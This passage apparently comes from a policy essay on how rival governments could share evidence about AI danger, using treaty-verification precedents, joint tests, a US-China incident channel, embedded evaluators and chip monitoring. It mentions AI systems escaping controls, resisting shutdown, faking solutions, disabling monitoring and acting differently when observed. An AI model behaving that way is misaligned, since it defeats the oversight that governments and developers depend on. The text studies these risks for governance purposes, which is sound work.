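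A government's private view of how bad a loss of control would be resembles a secret cost of war. It affects what that government demands but not what its rival could win, so a mediator may be able to work around it. Secrets about capability positions and the odds of sabotage resemble secret military strength, because whatever helps one state hurts the other. Secrets of this second kind can make any negotiation fail, and governments guard them most closely.

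Danger evidence fits neither description. An alarming test result in B's files makes the race worth less to A as well, so A would want to know the result if it could believe it. Fey and Ramsay's results do not cover a secret that is bad news for both sides, or a prize whose size changes with the terms, as it does when the states choose between stopping at 40 and at 80. They also assume a common prior, which the two governments may not have.

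A government can also know the facts without knowing that its rival knows them. Thomas Chadefaux argues in *What the Enemy Knows* (2020) that this uncertainty can lead to war even between states that are well informed about each other's strength.

In the AI example, suppose A's engineers discover that its data centers are as vulnerable as B thinks, so both governments now give sabotage a 90 percent chance of working. A halt at 40 would now suit both. But B does not know about the discovery. It thinks A is still confident and would insist on more than B is willing to give. B therefore sees no point in making an offer and attacks before A can improve its defenses, even though the two governments agree about the facts.

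Information that B's spies gather about A is less useful than information the two governments learn together. If B steals a report showing that A's scientists are worried, A does not know that B has seen it and cannot bargain on that basis. When both sides watch the same test, each knows that the other has seen the result.

### True information that does harm

Evidence that the threshold is far away can remove a stopping point. The stop at 80 became possible again when B adopted A's estimates. If both then concluded that the danger at each level was only half as great as A had thought, the smallest shares they would accept at 80 would add up to about 103 percent, and to more at 40 and 60. No stop would suit both of them, even though they would agree about the danger.

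If the evidence is correct, this does little harm, since a halt is hardly worthwhile when the danger is remote. But reassuring evidence is harder to interpret than alarming evidence. If a system escapes its controls in a test, it clearly can escape, but if it stays within them, the test shows only that it did so that time, and its more capable successor may behave differently. If both governments relaxed because of such results, they would also lose a safeguard that their disagreement had provided, because neither would be left to object.

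Safety research can leave both governments better off without restoring a stopping point. Suppose a new technique halves the chance of disaster at every level, and both governments accept this. The race is then worth 47 to A instead of 39, and −21 to B instead of −77. But A has less reason to stop, and the smallest shares still add up to at least 110 percent at every level. That would be a reasonable trade if nothing else changed. But if the technique also speeds up development, the race may run past 100 to levels where the danger is greater, which could cancel the improvement in safety.

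Many safety findings probably have this dual effect. Brundage observes that current AI systems sometimes respond to a programming problem with something that only looks like a solution. A company that learned to prevent this would have a more trustworthy system and also a better programmer that could help build the next system. If the leading state shared the method, the laggard would catch up a little. In the example, that would lower A's chance of winning and bring a stop at 40 closer, but A does not want to become weaker, and without an agreement a closer race could be more careless. A test that only detects the cheating seems safer to share than a method for preventing it, although a developer can use the same test to train the cheating out.

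## How rivals can exchange the information

An inspector who visits a foreign data center to confirm that a training run has stopped needs to know how many chips it holds, how they are connected and what they have been running. Her country could use the same facts to copy or sabotage the site. If her visit shows that the site is easy to attack, her government may come to prefer attacking it to keeping the agreement she came to verify.

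Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe a trade-off between transparency and security. An arms agreement needs enough monitoring to detect cheating, but not so much that it exposes a compliant state to attack. Suppose inspectors must see 60 percent of a site to detect cheating, but an enemy that had seen 50 percent could cripple it. Then no amount of inspection would be both sufficient and safe. If a better instrument lets inspectors detect cheating after seeing only 30 percent, any amount between 30 and 50 percent would work. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

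The trade-off is most severe for information about where each rival stands in AI capability and about the odds of sabotage, because an attacker most wants to know these things. Evidence of danger is easier to share. A developer can report its model's attempt to avoid shutdown without explaining how it trained the model.

### Whether AI is too hard to inspect

In their chapter of the Perry World House volume, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look almost identical and both are spreading through the whole economy. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but they are narrow and its facilities are large and visible, so inspectors can check it without seeing much else. Inspectors checking AI would have to look into a great many companies and military units, and would learn trade secrets and military weaknesses in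 the process.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose keeping military AI recognizable rather than limiting AI itself. A cartel of leading states and companies would do this, for example by requiring military AI to run on distinct hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets.

Katzke and Futerman reach nearly the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. They expect that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would have few ties to the rest of the economy, which are the conditions under which verification has worked in the past.

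The two pairs partly address different problems. Vaynman and Volpe want to know whether a weapon contains AI, while inspectors checking a joint halt need to know whether anyone is still training more capable systems, whatever their purpose. That is easier to determine if a government gathers its effort into one enormous project, as Katzke and Futerman assume, than while companies develop their best systems as commercial products. Marking military AI would not help much in either case, because a civilian system can also escape control.

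The essay in AI Frontiers on deterrence by sabotage gives four reasons why AI projects are hard to observe:

- Chips and data centers are visible, but better algorithms and training data can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected.
- A breakthrough may come faster than an intelligence service can recognize it.
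- Development is scattered over many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States.
- Spying to measure a rival's progress is hard to tell apart from spying to steal it.

Errors in either direction are dangerous. A state that sees its rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. It might also fail to notice a real bid.

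The essay is about states that watch each other without permission. Under an agreement, a state can list its laboratories and admit visitors, which makes the third and fourth problems easier to manage. The first problem gets no easier, because if the two states halt at an agreed level of capability and inspectors count chips, a better algorithm could take one state past that level with the same chips.

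### The dispute over Soviet test yields

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, which prohibited underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the yield of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded at stations outside the Soviet Union, and some of the larger tests seemed to exceed the limit. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of a likely violation. Soviet officials denied it and made similar accusations about American tests.

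Much of the trouble lay in the rock. Seismologists had worked out how to convert waves into yields largely from explosions in Nevada, where the ground absorbs a good deal of the energy. The older, harder rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits waves better, so an explosion there looks bigger from abroad than an equal one in Nevada. The usual conversion is

magnitude = a + b × log(yield).

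Here a depends on the site, and b is about 0.75. If a is 0.35 higher at Semipalatinsk, a 150-kiloton Soviet test there would look like one of about 440 kilotons to an analyst who used the Nevada formula. American agencies corrected for this, but experts disagreed about how large the correction should be.

Nobody in the West knew the true yield of a Soviet test, so no outsider could settle the matter. The treaty required each side to give the other the yields of a few past explosions so that it could calibrate its instruments, but only once both had ratified the treaty. The United States delayed ratification, partly because it doubted that it could verify Soviet compliance, and the delay held back data that might have eased that doubt.

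The two governments also preferred different instruments. The US government wanted to lower a cable into the ground near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and electrical pulses sent down it show how fast the crushed end is moving, which is faster for a larger explosion. This measures yield fairly directly, but it puts foreign technicians a few meters from a nuclear weapon. The Soviet government preferred seismometers, which can be placed much farther away. In 1986, private American scientists had already set some up near Semipalatinsk under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

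At the Moscow summit of 1988, the governments agreed to try both methods on each other's territory in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists helped measure an explosion in Nevada on August 17, and Americans helped measure one at Semipalatinsk on September 14. Both sides took cable readings and recorded the seismic waves at each site. They also exchanged data on earlier tests. To protect the bombs' designs, they agreed on equipment that kept the cables from picking up more than the measurement required.

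In the experiment, each side helped to measure the yield of an explosion on the other's test site. Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström (1989) compared the seismic and cable estimates for the Soviet explosion and found that they agreed closely. Seismology had been sound, provided that analysts used the right correction, and the charge of Soviet cheating looked much weaker. In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol that allowed cable measurements of tests planned above 50 kilotons, along with inspections and seismic stations inside each country. The treaty came into force that December, more than 16 years after it was signed.

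This precedent is encouraging for rivals who distrust each other's numbers, but less useful for rivals who disagree about danger. The superpowers had already agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons and disputed only whether a nuclear test had exceeded it. Two governments that have not agreed where to stop AI have no such limit to measure against. A joint measurement could show whether a model scores above some level on a test, but not whether people would lose control of it at that level.

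The main obstacle is converting test scores into estimates of danger. Scientists corrected their formula for estimating a bomb's size from seismic waves by setting off an explosion of known size and measuring the waves it made. Calibrating AI tests the same way would mean observing which scores precede a loss of control, and nobody can run that experiment safely. Smaller incidents, in which a system escapes supervision but people recover it, are a partial substitute. Unlike a bomb, an AI system may also behave differently because foreigners are watching.

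### Joint tests on agreed tasks

The nearest equivalent for AI would be a set of tests that both governments design and watch. Each might contribute half of the tasks, such as one that tempts a model to disable its own monitoring, and then run all of them on its own most capable system with the other's observers present. Both governments would then get the same evidence of danger at the same time. The tests would also reveal something about who is ahead, since a model that fails a task out of incompetence shows that its developer is behind.

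The most obvious way to cheat is to submit the wrong model for testing. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that the danger threshold is near. An honest test gives an alarming result 90 percent of the time if the threshold is near and 10 percent of the time if it is far off. Suppose also that there is an even chance the developer has swapped in a model that always behaves well. The observer's estimated probability that the threshold is near then changes as follows:

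| Result of the test | Honest test | Possible substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 90% | 90% |
| Reassuring | 10% | 37% |

The possibility of a swap makes a good result much less reassuring, but it doesn't weaken an alarming one, because the tame model would never have produced it. Joint tests are therefore better at alarming a relaxed government than at calming a frightened one. A laggard could also train a model to misbehave in front of visitors, which would make alarming results less credible too. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as many Chinese companies do, foreign scientists can repeat the test themselves, but only on the published models.

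Even a test conducted honestly can miss the source of a danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of finished models could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, also points out that much of the risk lies in the procedures around a model, such as whether a company monitors every copy it runs. Testing the model alone would not reveal gaps in those procedures.

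### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

A direct line between governments carries less information than a joint test, but sooner. One government can warn the other that something has gone wrong, for example that an AI agent has escaped a test and is attacking foreign computers. The receiver can often check the claim against its own networks. Such a warning is danger evidence. It also helps prevent retaliation, because Chinese officials might otherwise mistake an escaped American agent's break-in at a Chinese power company for deliberate sabotage.

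For the same reason, a state could use the channel to pass off a real attack as an accident. A government that has contained an incident at home, with no foreign victims, has little reason to report it through the channel, although the incident may provide as much evidence about the threshold as one that harmed foreigners.

The United States and China have begun to set up such a channel. According to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in September. On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue is to meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that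 it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

Six weeks later, most of the plans had not been carried out. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the countries were establishing the channel and that he expected them to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging methods is a cautious start because it reveals less than exchanging results, but it also does little to change either government's estimate of the danger. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reported that Trump and Xi would take the dialogue further when they met in Shenzhen that month.

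Trump and Xi met on November 19 and discussed AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives Bessent's account that both leaders agreed no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's version, in which Xi urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military AI.

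The leaders talked within the deadline, but by late November neither government seems to have reported a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or any use of the channel. The Shenzhen understanding is also hard to verify, as Vaynman and Volpe would predict, because an outside observer who sees a drone strike cannot tell whether an officer approved it.

### Evaluators inside the developers

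A developer can show its evidence to independent experts rather than to a rival, and the experts can publish their conclusions. This eases the trade-off between transparency and security because the details stay inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies the arrangement on the grounds that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power a model needed. A foreign government can read the published conclusions.

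Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access". Anthropic announced in mid-October that it had begun giving that kind of access to a team from METR. OpenAI followed on November 16 with a more limited pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Terms |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers with company laptops, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
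| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and records |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on the largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

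The terms of publication matter as much as the access. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News, drawing on TechCrunch) reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's findings. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Less trusted evaluators get worse terms, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, which helps readers judge how much to rely on its reassurances given what it could not see.

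OpenAI's critics think it has fallen short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. Anthropic has kept its promise more fully, though Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, also runs a joint business group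 with the company.

Embedded evaluators are probably the best source of danger evidence now, because they see models during training. But none of the named evaluators is Chinese, and officials in Beijing might suspect that American companies chose people who would agree with them. A Chinese evaluator with an Anthropic laptop would be more convincing to Beijing, but would bring back the inspector's problem at its worst. As a compromise, each government could choose evaluators from third countries, subject to the other's veto.

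Evaluators can also leak a developer's secrets unintentionally, and a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than the developer itself. METR, one such nonprofit, disclosed two security incidents this year. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in the second they systematically probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Monitoring the hardware

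AI chips could provide evidence of how their owners use them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of their series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", propose adding a security processor to each chip, inside a casing that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could certify facts about what the chip had done, or block forbidden computations. A rival could then learn, without seeing the model, that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, for instance. This would provide information about capability positions and compliance with a halt, but not about where the danger begins.

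A rival has to trust the processor, which is difficult if the other side designed it. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The two sides could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other, or they could fit each chip with two processors, one made by each side, and have the chip lock whenever the processors' outputs differ. Independent testers would also take random samples. If they examined one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 corrupted chips.

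What monitoring has to achieve depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In their model, a state compares keeping the agreement, worth 1, with cheating and racing. If winning the race is worth W, D is the chance of catastrophe and p is the first cheat's chance of winning, the state keeps the agreement when

W × (1 − D) × p < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for W and 10 percent for D as reasonable values. With these values, the agreement holds as long as p is below 0.74. If cheating is detected quickly, p stays near one half because the rival can start racing again almost at once. The longer detection takes, the larger the lead the cheat can build.

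They give both states the same estimate of the danger. If the states disagree, as A and B did in the worked example, the formula gives each a different limit. B puts the chance of disaster at 80 percent, so it would keep the agreement even if cheating guaranteed victory. A puts it at 10 percent and would cheat once p, the chance that cheating brings victory, passed 0.74. The monitoring must therefore be good enough to restrain the less worried government, which means the more worried one has to accept intrusive inspections of its own sites.

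The same condition applies to joining. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would value the race at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 and turn down an equal agreement. The leader would sign if the laggard conceded enough to make the agreement worth more than 1.08 to the leader, or if the leader came to think the danger was above about 17 percent.

States must still choose whether the chips will report violations or block them. If chips only report violations, both states keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, and a sudden and dangerous race could follow if the agreement breaks down. If chips block forbidden work, a state that finds a way around the lock gains a bigger lead, because its rival's chips are still locked. Either design must also account for older chips that lack the processor, secret factories, and algorithms that need fewer chips each year. Aarne and Petrie admit that the model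 is crude. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, although most states would rather lose to a rival state than to AI, so it may understate the appeal of cheating.

Events in November made the first step harder. According to The Straits Times, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips on November 16, and Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. A monitoring scheme that covered only American chip designs would miss more of China's computing power every year.

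### A mediator who keeps secrets

Some secrets are too dangerous to show a rival in any form, but a third party might still be able to use them. In *Mediation and Peace* (2015), Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani studied a mediator who talks to each side in private and then recommends a settlement that either may reject. They found that such a mediator can prevent war as effectively as an arbitrator who can enforce a decision. The mediator helps because it can withhold from a strong state some of what it knows about a weak one.

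An example loosely based on their model shows how this works. Two states dispute a prize of 100, and war would destroy 20 of it. Each state has a 40 percent chance of being strong and knows only its own strength. A strong state beats a weak one three times in four, and states of equal strength are equally likely to win. A strong state expects 60 from fighting a weak rival and 40 from fighting a strong one, for an average of 52 given the odds of meeting each. If the only possible settlement is an even split, which gives each state 50, every strong state attacks, and war follows in 64 percent of cases.

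The mediator instead asks each state how strong it is and announces in advance how it will respond.

| What the states report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends an even split |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 60–40 three times in four, otherwise an even split |
| Both strong | Recommends an even split three times in eight, otherwise walks away |

A strong state that hears "even split" can't tell what its rival reported. Under the mediator's rule, the rival is equally likely to be strong or weak, so fighting is worth only 50 on average and the state has no reason to refuse. If it knew the rival was weak, it would fight. A weak state gains nothing by claiming to be strong, because the mediator might then walk away and leave it facing a strong opponent. War now follows in only 10 percent of cases, when the mediator walks away from two strong states.

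Mediation suits secrets about how far each rival has got in AI and how well it could sabotage the other. Each state would tell the mediator these secrets, and the mediator would reveal only a proposed stopping point. Both would have to believe that the mediator could keep the secrets from the other side and from hackers. The mediator must also walk away as often as promised, which is hard for someone whose purpose is peace. If the mediator always stayed, weak states would learn to bluff.

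### Disclosing only if the other side does

Two governments may each be willing to share information, but only if the other does too. Whichever goes first gives its rival an advantage if the rival then stays silent. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton (2023) address this problem by letting each player commit in advance to reveal what it knows if the other has made a matching commitment, and to reveal nothing otherwise. They prove that, under certain conditions, this lets the players reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

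The conditions are demanding because each side must be able to prove that what it reveals is true and to verify that the other is committed. Both sides must also commit to how they will act on what they learn. DiGiovanni and Clifton have in mind computer programs that can read one another's code, but governments cannot inspect one another in this way.

Governments can approximate the device by exchanging information in small batches. If each has 100 incident reports and they trade ten at a time, a side whose rival stops cooperating will have handed over at most ten reports without getting any in return. Each could first publish a digital fingerprint of all its reports, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word. This would show that nobody had rewritten a report after seeing the other side's, but not that the reports were honest or complete.

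Evidence of danger suits this kind of exchange because it stays useful after both sides have it. Knowledge about sabotage often loses its value when shared. If B revealed its hidden access to A's data centers, for example, A could close the security gap and B would lose that access. B would agree to reveal it only if A promised to leave the gap open, which B could not easily check, or gave B something else in return.

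Rivals also need to choose the condition for disclosure carefully. The release of the yield data promised in 1974 was conditional too, but it depended on ratification of the whole treaty, so the data were withheld while politicians argued about the rest. The American and Chinese governments risk a similar delay. According to Global Times, Beijing placed the follow-up to the first AI dialogue within its trade talks with Washington, where a dispute over tariffs or chips could hold up an exchange of test results that both sides wanted.
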